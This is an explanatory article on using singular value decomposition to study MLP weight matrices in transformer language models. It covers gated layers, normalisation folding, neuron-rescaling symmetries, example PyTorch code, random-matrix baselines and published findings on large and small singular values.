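# Singular value decomposition of MLP weight matrices in language models: how to do it, what it has found, and how it relates to behaviour

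## What an MLP layer computes and what SVD says about its matrices

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength, by which the pieces are ranked. In a language model, the feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, usually hold the largest share of the weights. Applying SVD to their weight matrices is one way to study what a layer responds to and what it produces without running the model on any text. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. The mathematics of SVD is settled, but it is still unclear how closely the pieces correspond to anything a model does, such as refusing a harmful request.

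### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or part of one) into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. A layer "reads" the stream by applying a linear map to it, and "writes" to it by applying another linear map and adding the result. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

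Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes along a direction stays there until another layer cancels it. Directions from different layers' weights can therefore be compared with each other and with the unembedding. However, Elhage and colleagues made much more progress on attention than on MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

A plain MLP layer computes

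MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

where x is the residual vector, after a normalisation step that can wait until the next section. The input matrix W_in maps x to a wider hidden layer, whose entries are the neurons. The function f then acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative values with zero, and GELU is a smooth relative of it. The output matrix W_out maps the result back to the width of the stream. (Some models also add constant vectors, the biases.) Put neuron by neuron: neuron j takes the dot product of x with row j of W_in, passes it through f, and adds that multiple of column j of W_out to the stream.

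Most recent models have a gated MLP, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. It has three matrices. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives the usual form, without biases:

MLP(x) = W_down( f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_down corresponds to W_out. The function f is commonly SiLU, with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and the layer is then called "SwiGLU". Shazeer reduced the gated hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 so that the variants he compared had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text (lower is better), against 1.677 for plain ReLU. He offered no explanation for the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive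 Tail Necessary?* (2026).

The gate makes SVD harder to interpret because neither input matrix alone determines what a neuron does. A plain MLP has one input matrix, whose rows determine which residual vectors excite which neurons. In a gated MLP, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, so a vector that strongly matches a row of W_up produces almost nothing if that neuron's gate is near zero. The product can also be negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's value cannot.

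Meta's open model Muse Glimmer, for example, has 52 layers, a residual stream of 6,656 dimensions and 19,968 hidden neurons per MLP layer, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The hidden layer is exactly three times as wide as the stream, whereas Elhage and colleagues gave four times as typical. Each MLP matrix therefore holds about 133 million weights, and the 156 MLP matrices together account for roughly 20.7 billion of the 25.16 billion parameters in the transformer blocks.

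### SVD as detecting, scaling and writing

For any real matrix W, the SVD is

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another in the input space, and the uᵢ are the same in the output space. The singular values σᵢ are zero or positive, in descending order, and the whole list of them is the spectrum. One term of the sum is a singular component. Multiplying W by an input x gives

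W x = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

so each component does three things in turn. It measures how much of x lies along vᵢ (detect), multiplies that amount by σᵢ (scale), and adds the corresponding multiple of uᵢ to the output (write). The first input direction v₁ is the unit vector that W stretches the most, and σ₁ is the length it ends up with. The second is the one W stretches most among the vectors at right angles to v₁, and so on down the list.

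An SVD resembles the neuron-by-neuron description of an MLP, in which each neuron also has a direction it detects and a direction it writes. But an SVD has no nonlinear function between the two steps, and its directions are orthogonal. Neurons' directions generally aren't, and they can't all be when there are three times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Each matrix in an MLP layer needs its own SVD because the nonlinear function f sits between the matrices, so they can't be multiplied into one.

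If W multiplies a column vector, as in W x, the left singular vectors uᵢ are the output directions and the right singular vectors vᵢ are the input directions. This convention applies from here on, and the table applies it to Muse Glimmer's shapes.

| Matrix | Shape, as W x | Input directions v (right) | Output directions u (left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_gate, W_up | 19,968 × 6,656 | residual stream | hidden neurons |
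| W_down | 6,656 × 19,968 | hidden neurons | residual stream |

*Muse Glimmer 30B* gives all three shapes in the reverse order, which suits multiplying a row vector by the matrix (x W), and Shazeer writes his equations in that order too. Transposing a matrix keeps its singular values the same but swaps its left and right singular vectors. So a paper's "left singular vectors of the down-projection" may be output directions in the residual stream or input directions among the neurons, depending on how the matrix was stored. You can tell which they are by their length. In this model, residual-side vectors have 6,656 entries and hidden-side vectors have 19,968.

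A matrix has no more non-zero singular values than the length of its shorter side, which is 6,656 here. W_down therefore sends at least 13,312 dimensions of the hidden space to zero, and patterns of neuron values in those dimensions never reach the residual stream. The shapes of W_gate and W_up don't force any such loss. Every residual direction reaches the neurons with at least a little strength unless some of these matrices' singular values are zero.

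SVD suits the residual side of these matrices better than the hidden side. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives the stream's individual coordinates no special meaning. Such a rotation also leaves the spectrum and the hidden-side singular vectors unchanged, and only rotates the residual-side ones. In trained models, however, the coordinates do matter. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a later Anthropic study, tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. SVD ignores any information those coordinates carry. The loss is clearer on the hidden side, where a singular vector usually mixes many neurons, even though f acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would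 change what the layer computes.

### A matrix small enough to work by hand

Take a layer with two hidden neurons and a two-dimensional residual stream, and let its output matrix be

```
W_out =  | 3  0 |
         | 4  5 |
```

Per unit of activation, the first neuron writes (3, 4) and the second writes (0, 5). Both columns have length 5, so the neurons are equally strong when considered individually.

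The input directions are the eigenvectors of W_outᵀ W_out (the vectors that this product only stretches), and the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues. The product is

```
W_outᵀ W_out =  | 25  20 |
                | 20  25 |
```

with eigenvalues 45 and 5. Hence σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, with input directions v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Applying W_out to v₁ gives (3, 9)/√2, and dividing by σ₁ leaves the output direction u₁ = (1, 3)/√10. The same steps for v₂ give u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. Written out, the two components add up to the original matrix:

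```
| 3  0 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4.5  4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

When both neurons are active together, the matrix writes strongly along (1, 3) because their columns point in similar directions and reinforce each other. It writes the difference between the neurons' values much more weakly, along (3, −1). The two column lengths alone don't show this. The squares of all the entries sum to 50, which equals σ₁² + σ₂². The first component accounts for 90% of this total and the second for 10%.

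Those percentages matter for approximating the matrix with one of lower rank. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) showed that the closest matrix of rank r, meaning one with just r non-zero singular values, keeps the r largest singular components of the original and drops the rest. The error, measured as the sum of squared differences over all entries, is then the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In the example, keeping only the first component leaves an error of 5 out of 50, and no other rank-one matrix does better. Deleting either neuron also leaves a rank-one matrix, but with an error of 25. The best approximation is unique unless the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped. Repeated singular values also cause other difficulties for interpretation.

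The error measure weights every entry of the matrix equally, so the best approximation by that measure may not be the one that least harms the model's predictions. The theorem also doesn't show that a component stands for anything. Eckart and Young faced this problem with matrices of people's scores on psychological tests, where the hope was that the components would be separate mental abilities. They treated that interpretation as a hypothesis, which would gain support if two groups of people took the same tests and separate decompositions of their scores produced test-side vectors that agreed. The hypothesis that a singular component of an MLP matrix is a unit of the model's computation likewise needs evidence from outside the decomposition.

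### Both ends of a direction

Even when all the singular values differ, the SVD doesn't determine the shared sign of each pair of singular vectors u and v. Replacing them by −u and −v leaves their product unchanged because the minus signs cancel. In the example, v₁ = (−1, −1)/√2 with u₁ = (−1, −3)/√10 describes the first component equally well.

Software has to return one version or the other. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, noted that the choice is a by-product of the numerical computation and has no meaning for the data. They gave one four-by-four matrix to two standard MATLAB routines, and the first three pairs of singular vectors came back with opposite signs. One of the routines has a random element, so its signs may change between runs. Bro and colleagues proposed to fix the sign by pointing each singular vector the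 way most of the matrix's columns or rows point. This works for u₁ above, since both neurons' columns lie on its positive side, but it doesn't work for u₂, because the two columns lie exactly as far to opposite sides.

An output direction u and its opposite −u can favour quite different tokens when passed through the unembedding, so it is safest to inspect both. A token list from only one of them misses half of what the component writes. An input along v always gives an output along u, and an input along −v gives an output along −u, so flipping the sign of one vector requires flipping the other.

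### Weights and activations

A model's weights are the same for every prompt. Its activations, which include the residual stream and the neurons' values, are the vectors it computes when it processes a particular text. If we know W_out, we can calculate what it would return for any hidden vector, including vectors that no text ever produces. Activations only show what the layer did on the texts that were run.

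The ranking of components by singular value may not match their ranking by contribution to the layer's output. Because the output directions are orthogonal, the average squared length of W_out h over a set of hidden vectors h is the sum over i of σᵢ² times the average of (vᵢ · h)². A component's contribution therefore depends on both its singular value and how large the hidden vectors are along its input direction. For example, if the toy layer were gated, its neurons might usually take opposite values. The hidden vector h = (2, −2) would then give the output (6, −2), which comes entirely from the second component, despite its smaller singular value. If the layer used ReLU neurons instead, their values would never be negative, so v₁ · h could not be negative either. The first component would then only write towards (1, 3), although the matrix itself also allows the opposite direction.

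Much of what researchers know about behaviour inside these models comes from behavioural directions, which are directions in activations whose presence or strength goes with a behaviour. To find one for refusal, a researcher can run the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, average the residual vectors at one layer for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result depends on the prompts as well as the weights and, unlike a singular vector, has a definite sign. It lies in the same space as the residual-side singular vectors, so the angle between them is easy to calculate. A small angle would show that a matrix can read or write along that direction, but researchers would need to examine activations to learn whether it does so when the model refuses.

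## Choosing and preparing the matrix

Each matrix in an MLP layer has its own SVD, so the first step is to choose a matrix. An analysis of what the layer writes to the residual stream uses the output directions u of the output matrix (W_out, or W_down in a gated MLP). An analysis of what the layer responds to uses the input directions v of W_in, or of W_gate and W_up in a gated MLP. In both cases, these vectors lie in the residual stream space, as behavioural directions do.

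In a gated MLP, it's worth decomposing both input matrices. A strong input direction of W_gate changes which neurons are active, while a strong input direction of W_up only affects neurons whose gates are open.

Hidden-side vectors have a narrower use, which is to find neurons to examine individually. The first input direction of W_down is the pattern of neuron values that produces the strongest write to the residual stream, and its largest entries identify the neurons that contribute most to it.

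### Folding in the normalisation layer

The MLP doesn't receive the residual vector x directly. A normalisation layer rescales it first. RMSNorm, the usual kind in recent models, divides x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate k by a learned number γ_k. If x̂ is the vector after the division, the input matrix computes

W_in (γ ⊙ x̂) = (W_in diag(γ)) x̂

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Folding means replacing W_in by the product in brackets, which multiplies column k of W_in by γ_k. In a gated MLP the same step applies to W_gate and W_up. The folded matrix acts on x̂, which points the same way as x, so its input directions are directions in the residual stream.

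Unless the normalisation gain γ is folded into the MLP's input matrices, their input singular vectors are generally not the directions the MLP responds to in the residual stream. For example, if γ = (2, 0.5) and an unfolded matrix has the input singular vector v = (1, 1)/√2, that component responds to γ ⊙ v, which points along (2, 0.5), 31° away from v. Multiplying each vector by γ afterwards doesn't recover the SVD of the folded matrix, because the corrected vectors are generally not orthogonal. Folding also removes an arbitrary dependence on how training split the scale between γ and the input matrices. Halving γ_k and doubling column k of those matrices leaves the model unchanged, but generally changes the SVD of the unfolded matrices.

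The division by the root mean square can't be folded into the matrix because the divisor differs from token to token. But it scales the whole vector by one positive number, so it doesn't affect which components respond most strongly to a given token.

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries of x and adds a learned bias β. This bias can be folded into the layer's own, which becomes b_in + W_in β. Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along the all-ones vector, so the mean of each row of the folded W_in should be subtracted too. Otherwise a singular vector may include a component in the all-ones direction, where the normalised input is always zero. TransformerLens, a Python library for interpretability research, automates these steps, and its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* also centres the matrices that write to the residual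 stream, including W_out. According to the library's documentation, centring and bias folding should be switched off for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

A library may already have folded and centred the weights, which is easy to miss. TransformerLens used to do both by default, but version 3.0 introduced a loader that keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Switching a script to the new loader can therefore change the singular vectors it returns for the same model. TransformerLens also has a class for analysing the singular vectors of W_in and W_out. According to its documentation, *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, the older default settings replicate the original published analysis poorly, and numerical instability makes results differ between devices.

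Gemma 2 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The learned scale of this second normalisation multiplies the rows of W_down, so an output direction of the raw W_down isn't quite the direction that reaches the stream. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) handled this in its intervention tests on Gemma-2-2B by adding directions after the second normalisation.

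### Biases

Llama-style models typically have no MLP biases (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026), but GPT-2 does. It is simplest to leave the biases out of the SVD and report them separately. The input bias shifts the point at which each neuron becomes active, and the output bias adds the same vector to the residual stream for every token.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead attach the bias to the matrix and extend the input by a constant 1. This turns "multiply, then add" into a single multiplication. It suits their experiments, which scale components up or down and have to reproduce the layer's full output. However, it changes the directions. If the toy layer from the previous section had an output bias of (5, 0), the extended matrix would be

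```
| 3  0  5 |
| 4  5  0 |
```

With the bias added as a column, the matrix has singular values 7.07 and 5. Its top output direction is (3, 4)/5, about 18° from the (1, 3)/√10 of the matrix without the bias. The constant input that multiplies the bias column is also arbitrary. An input of 10 with a bias column of (0.5, 0) describes the same layer, but the top output direction is then almost the same as without the bias. It is therefore safer to keep the bias separate when finding directions.

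### Linear substitutes for a nonlinear layer

The product W_out W_in omits the function f that the layer applies to each neuron between the two matrices, so decomposing it can misrepresent the layer, even though each component would conveniently have a residual-stream direction at both ends. For example, take a layer with a one-dimensional stream and two ReLU neurons, one reading x and the other −x, each of which writes its value with weight 1. The layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, but the product of the matrices is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, which maps every input to 0.

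A gated MLP at least has a form that shows what is missing. With folded matrices,

MLP(x) = W_down diag(f(W_gate x̂)) W_up x̂

For any one input, this is a product of three matrices. The middle one holds the gate values, which change with the input, so a researcher who wants a single matrix for all inputs has to choose a fixed middle matrix.

Manvi and Tajreen scored each direction by the share of the squared length of a site's actual output that lay along it, averaged over tokens, minus the same share for a random direction. They also cut each matrix into blocks of columns before decomposing it, which a later section covers. The raw W_up failed their checks, so they replaced it with diag(ḡ) W_up, where ḡ holds each neuron's mean gate activation on a sample of Wikipedia text, and kept W_down diag(ḡ) W_up as a fallback. With these substitutes, W_up passed in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

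This is fairly weak evidence for the substitutes, because the program tried several block sizes and versions of the map for each layer and kept the best that passed, and the thresholds were lower for the substitutes than for other matrices. A mean also doesn't show when a gate opens. A neuron whose gate is 2 on one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise has the same mean, 0.02, as one whose gate is always 0.02.

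Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, avoids averaging by building a separate linear map for each input. For a single MLP layer, the method runs the model on a prompt, records the gate values and the normalisation's divisor, and treats them as constants. The remaining expression is linear in x and reproduces the layer's output for that prompt. Golden applies the same idea to every layer, including attention, and obtains one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing the results gives the final vector. The software computes the matrices by differentiating the output with respect to the input while holding the recorded quantities fixed, because ordinary derivatives don't reproduce the output.

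The reconstruction had a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, on models up to Qwen 3 14B. Golden then took the SVD of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B's most likely next word was "most". Output directions matched candidate next words such as "most" and "first". Input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some words that had no clear relation to the prompt.

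Golden's map holds only for the prompt that produced it, and Golden expects it to be extremely different even a short distance away. The small error also doesn't show that the map's singular vectors are the right ones, because the result depends on which factors are held constant. Consider a single SwiGLU neuron with gate row g, value row a and output column b. SiLU(z) equals z times a factor between 0 and 1, so its contribution is

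s(g · x̂) (g · x̂) (a · x̂) b, where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Fixing the whole gate leaves a linear map whose input direction is a, while fixing the s term and a · x̂ leaves one whose input direction is g. Both maps reproduce the output exactly for that input, but they lead to different interpretations of what the neuron detects.

Golden also used the maps for steering, mixing the one from "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer while the model continued an unrelated sentence. In a single pilot example from each of three models, the continuation mentioned the bridge. This supports the claim that the whole map carries the concept, but it doesn't test the individual singular vectors.

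### Rescaling neurons without changing the model

Different weights can define exactly the same MLP. The simplest example is reordering the neurons, which applies the same permutation to the rows of the input matrices and the columns of the output matrix. This leaves the singular values and the residual-side vectors unchanged and only reorders the entries of the hidden-side vectors. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) derives this symmetry for SwiGLU.

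A second freedom matters much more for SVD. In a gated MLP, what a neuron writes is proportional to both its W_up row and its W_down column, so multiplying the column by c and dividing the row by c cancels out for every input. This works for any c other than zero, and each neuron can have its own. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) combines both freedoms in one formula, where P reorders the neurons and D is a diagonal matrix of scales:

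W_gate′ = P W_gate, W_up′ = D P W_up, W_down′ = W_down P⁻¹ D⁻¹

Now suppose that the toy output matrix belongs to a gated MLP. Doubling its first column and halving the first row of W_up changes nothing the model does, but the matrix becomes

```
| 3  0 |          | 6  0 |
| 4  5 |   -->    | 8  5 |
```

The singular values go from 6.71 and 2.24 to 10.83 and 2.77. The top output direction turns by about 12°, from 71.6° above the horizontal axis to 59.4°.

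The general rule comes from the fact that the output directions are the eigenvectors of W_down W_downᵀ. If w_j is the original column of neuron j and c_j is the factor applied to it, that matrix equals

Σ c_j² w_j w_jᵀ

The output directions thus depend on a weighted sum over neurons, and the model's behaviour doesn't constrain the weights c_j². In the toy example, as c₁ goes from very small to very large, the top direction moves from near the second neuron's column, at 90°, to near the first neuron's, at 53.1°, passing through every angle in between. In a real layer, scaling up any chosen neuron enough brings the top output direction as close as one likes to that neuron's column. Muse Glimmer's MLPs have 1,038,336 such free scales, one for each hidden neuron.

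Scaling a row of W_gate changes the shape of the gate's response, and in general no change elsewhere in the layer can undo this, because SiLU(cz) isn't c times SiLU(z). *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes this point and contrasts it with a plain ReLU MLP, where rescaling W_in can be offset in W_out because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c.

GPT-2's plain MLP uses GELU, for which the cancellation isn't exact either. For example, GELU(1) is 0.84, but half of GELU(2) is 0.98. GELU is nearly the same as ReLU for large positive inputs, so some rescalings of GPT-2's neurons would change its behaviour only slightly.

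### Whether singular vectors are natural units

Two gated models can give identical outputs on every input and still have different singular vectors for W_up and W_down. Ahmad and colleagues call singular vectors "a natural coordinate system" that isolates independent computational units, and Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, claim that MLP matrices have a "natural decomposition" into detector and effector pairs. If "natural" means that the function the model computes determines the units, these claims are false for W_up and W_down in gated models.

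Xue and Andrzejak ran their experiments on the GPT-2 family, where exact rescaling isn't available, so the argument doesn't refute their results. It does mean that a finding about GPT-2's W_out can't be applied to the W_down of a current model without further evidence. The argument doesn't apply to the folded W_gate, because the MLP's function determines its singular directions, but this doesn't by itself make a direction a unit of computation.

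One reply is that training fixes the scales, and weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, gives this some support. If a neuron's W_up row has length p and its W_down column has length q, then dividing the row by c and multiplying the column by c makes the sum of their squared lengths p²/c² + c²q². This sum is smallest when the rescaled lengths are equal, so a training method that penalised squared weights and ran to its optimum would settle on one scale for each neuron.

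However, real training also depends on the starting weights. Multiplying a W_down column by c and dividing the matching W_up row by c gives an equivalent model, but it multiplies the row's gradient by c and divides the column's gradient by c. The two models can therefore diverge as soon as training continues. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) concludes that no standard optimiser treats equivalent transformers equivalently. Its tests on two small SwiGLU models, with 12 and 48 layers, found that rescaling the value and output matrices made training worse, though each setting had only one run. The scales in a finished model therefore partly reflect the starting weights and the optimiser rather than the computation. They may also have been changed after training. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* does this to make the stored numbers more repetitive and the file smaller.

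Another option is to normalise the columns of W_down to length 1 before taking the SVD. The original and rescaled toy matrices then give the same directions. Scaling the rows of W_up to length 1 and moving their lengths into W_down would also achieve this, as would making each neuron's row and column equally long, which the weight-decay argument suggests. However, the three rules can give different directions. If the toy layer's W_up rows have lengths 2 and 1, they put the top output direction at 71.6°, 59.4° and 64.5° respectively. Choosing between them requires a reason from outside the SVD.

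Some matrices avoid the problem because the scales cancel inside them. Examples are W_down diag(ḡ) W_up and Golden's map for a single input. The directions of greatest variation in the layer's outputs are also unaffected. Manvi and Tajreen's preferred substitute, diag(ḡ) W_up, still has the problem because it leaves out W_down. All of these require running the model, whereas part of SVD's appeal is that it needs only the weights.

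For an analysis of weights alone, a quick safeguard is to rescale the neurons at random, for instance by factors between ½ and 2, and repeat the SVD several times. An output direction that persists across these runs doesn't depend much on the particular neuron scales in the weight file. Many directions could pass this test.

### Code and cost

The decomposition itself takes one line. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses unembedding matrices with five lines of PyTorch and no text input. An MLP layer needs a few more because of folding. This example uses Qwen3-0.6B, a small gated model without MLP biases:

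```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B").float()
layer = model.model.layers[20]

with torch.no_grad():
    # despite its name, this is the norm just before the MLP
    gamma = layer.post_attention_layernorm.weight
    W_gate = layer.mlp.gate_proj.weight * gamma   # scales the columns
    W_up = layer.mlp.up_proj.weight * gamma
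    W_down = layer.mlp.down_proj.weight

    U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(W_down, full_matrices=False)
    writes = U.T       # row i is output direction i
    _, S_gate, reads = torch.linalg.svd(W_gate, full_matrices=False)
    # row i of reads is input direction i of W_gate
```

PyTorch stores these matrices in the W x order, so the left and right vectors have the meanings used here. The code calls `.float()` because the SVD routine doesn't accept 16-bit weights. Llama models use the same names. Gemma 2 names the normalisation layer before the MLP differently and stores its learned scale minus 1, so the code would have to use that name and add 1 to the stored value.

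In Muse Glimmer, a larger current model, an MLP matrix takes up 532 megabytes in 32-bit precision, and the matrix and its SVD together take up about 1.2 gigabytes, plus working space. A standard algorithm takes roughly 6mn² + 20n³ operations for an m × n matrix with m ≥ n, or about 11 trillion here. At a sustained trillion operations per second, that is 11 seconds per matrix and about half an hour for all 156. The SVDs only have to be computed once per model, whereas Golden's maps have to be computed again for every new prompt, which took about 20 seconds for a single eight-token prompt on Qwen 3 14B.

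## Reading the spectrum: what large and small singular values show

Even a matrix of random numbers has a largest and a smallest singular value, so a weight matrix's spectrum is informative only when compared with that of a random matrix. This comparison is natural for MLP matrices because their entries are usually independent random numbers at the start of training.

### The random baseline

Take an m × n matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If m and n are large, nearly all of its singular values lie between

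s |√m − √n| and s (√m + √n)

For a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, the shape of the MLP matrices in Llama 2 7B, the two square roots are 64 and 104.9. With s = 0.02, the singular values run from 0.82 to 3.38. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their density between these two edges, ν₋ and ν₊. If m is the shorter side, the density at ν is

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν)

Singular values above the upper edge belong to directions that the trained matrix amplifies more than a random matrix would, and values below the lower edge belong to directions that it suppresses. The lower edge for a square matrix is zero, so values can fall below it only in matrices that aren't square, such as MLP matrices.

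Training may have changed a direction even if its singular value lies between the edges. Suppose training adds one component of strength θ to the random matrix above. This produces a singular value beyond the upper edge only if θ exceeds s(mn)^¼, which is 1.64 here. A weaker component makes no visible change to the spectrum. At θ = 2 the top singular value is 3.44, just past the edge, but its singular vector on the 4,096-dimensional side has a cosine of only about 0.62 with the added direction. Directions with singular values barely outside the random range are therefore less reliable than those with values far outside it.

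The formula also assumes a mean of zero and no extreme entries, and a trained matrix can violate both assumptions without containing much structure. If the entries had a mean of 0.001, the matrix would have a singular value of about 7, twice the upper edge. One huge entry would also produce an outlier. A useful control is to shuffle the trained entries randomly and take the SVD of the result. Shuffling preserves the mean, the variance and every extreme value, so any clear difference between the two spectra must come from how training arranged the entries.

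A full shuffle also evens out the lengths of the neurons' rows or columns. Unequal lengths widen a spectrum on their own. For W_up and W_down in a gated MLP, the lengths are also partly arbitrary, because neurons can be rescaled without changing the model's output. Shuffling only within each neuron's row of W_up or column of W_down keeps the lengths, so it is a stricter control.

Both shuffles leave a problem at the lower end of the spectrum. If a few large components hold half of the squared total, the measured s is √2 times the correct value for the remaining components. In the example, this raises the computed lower edge from 0.82 to 1.16, so many ordinary singular values fall below it. Fitting s to the middle of the spectrum avoids this.

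### Stable rank and effective rank

Two numbers are in common use for how widely a spectrum spreads over its components. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²

For the toy output matrix, with squared singular values 45 and 5, it is 50/45 = 1.11. Effective rank uses entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is component i's share of the total. With shares of the squared singular values, 0.9 and 0.1, the toy matrix has an effective rank of 1.38. However, *Muon$^p$* (2026), a paper on optimisers, computes the shares from the singular values themselves. They are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. Values from two papers are only comparable if both use the same definition.

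These measures also need a random baseline. The random 4,096 × 11,008 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,580, or 39% of the maximum, and an effective rank of about 3,400 when computed from squared singular values. For a random square matrix, the stable rank is 25% of the maximum.

The two measures can also disagree sharply because stable rank depends heavily on σ₁. Adding one component of strength 10 to the random matrix cuts its stable rank from 1,580 to about 170, but its effective rank falls only to about 3,360 because the other singular values barely change.

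Rescaling neurons changes both numbers. Doubling the toy matrix's first column lowers its stable rank to 1.07 and its effective rank to 1.26.

The following lines continue the earlier code for W_down:

```python
s = W_down.std()
m, n = W_down.shape
edges = s * abs(m**0.5 - n**0.5), s * (m**0.5 + n**0.5)

order = torch.randperm(W_down.numel())
shuffled = W_down.flatten()[order].view_as(W_down)
S_random = torch.linalg.svdvals(shuffled)

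p = S**2 / (S**2).sum()
stable_rank = 1 / p[0]
effective_rank = torch.exp(-(p * p.log()).sum())
```

### Departures at both ends of the spectrum

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024; final version at NeurIPS 2025), compared trained matrices from BERT-base, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Their earlier paper, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), had placed the information in a few large singular values. In the language models, they found that some of the smallest singular values also departed from the law.

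In all three models, the query matrices in the attention layers departed much further from the random law than the output matrices, which stayed close to it. The table gives the departures in block 10 of the two models that generate text.

| Matrix | Pythia-410m | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | large values | large values |
| Key, value | large values | both ends |
| Attention output | none | none |
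| MLP gate | (no such matrix) | both ends |
| MLP up | both ends | both ends |
| MLP down | both ends | no small outliers |

BERT's up-projection in block 10 also departed at both ends of the spectrum. Staats and colleagues suspected that some of the weights in Llama's down-projection are redundant because it comes at the end of a gated unit.

They then checked whether the outlying singular vectors had anything to do with the data. For each matrix they ran the model on ordinary text (WikiText or BookCorpus), collected the vectors that enter the matrix, and computed the eigenvectors f_j of their covariance. These are uncorrelated directions of variation in the input. Each input singular vector v_k received the score

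O_k = max over j of (v_k · f_j)

For an up-projection, this compares directions in the residual stream, and for a down-projection, it compares patterns of neuron values. The scores were generally much higher where a spectrum departed from the random law than elsewhere. In BERT's up-projection, the scores exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, whereas a random direction in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. The match at the low end varied by layer. In Llama's down-projection, it appeared in block 5 but barely in block 10, and in Pythia's, it appeared in block 10 but not in block 15.

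This is good evidence that training shaped the small components, but it doesn't show that they matter to the output. A score of 0.5 means that the best-matching eigenvector accounts for only a quarter of the singular vector's squared length, and that eigenvector may be one along which the input barely varies.

A small component can contribute a lot when the inputs are large along its direction, as in the toy layer whose neurons took opposite values. Staats and colleagues pointed out that in a non-square matrix every singular value starts well above zero, so training can change the balance between directions by reducing one of these values. The NeurIPS version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds a linear random-matrix model of how small components can carry more information than larger ones.

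### Removing groups of singular values

Staats and colleagues tested which singular values matter most by removing some of them from Pythia. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups (deciles), then set one decile to zero in one type of matrix across every layer. They measured the resulting rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest decile did the most damage for every matrix type. For the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest decile did more damage than removing deciles from the middle. Keeping only the largest singular values would therefore discard some of the more useful components.

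In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They removed one decile of singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the largest decile brought accuracy close to chance in both cases. Removing the smallest decile before fine-tuning changed accuracy no more than the variation between five random seeds, but removing it afterwards cut accuracy sharply. According to the NeurIPS abstract, the smallest decile can be the third most influential after fine-tuning.

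The earlier version of the paper concluded that small singular values matter mainly once a model has been fine-tuned. Comparing removal before and after fine-tuning gives weaker support for this than it appears to, because a model that loses components before fine-tuning can repair the damage during fine-tuning. Removing small components also raised Pythia's perplexity without any fine-tuning. The paper also suggested that pruning small components could erase a model's alignment, but it extrapolated this from BoolQ accuracy. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a student project with DistilBERT models, found that the smallest values were critical early in fine-tuning and mattered less after longer training.

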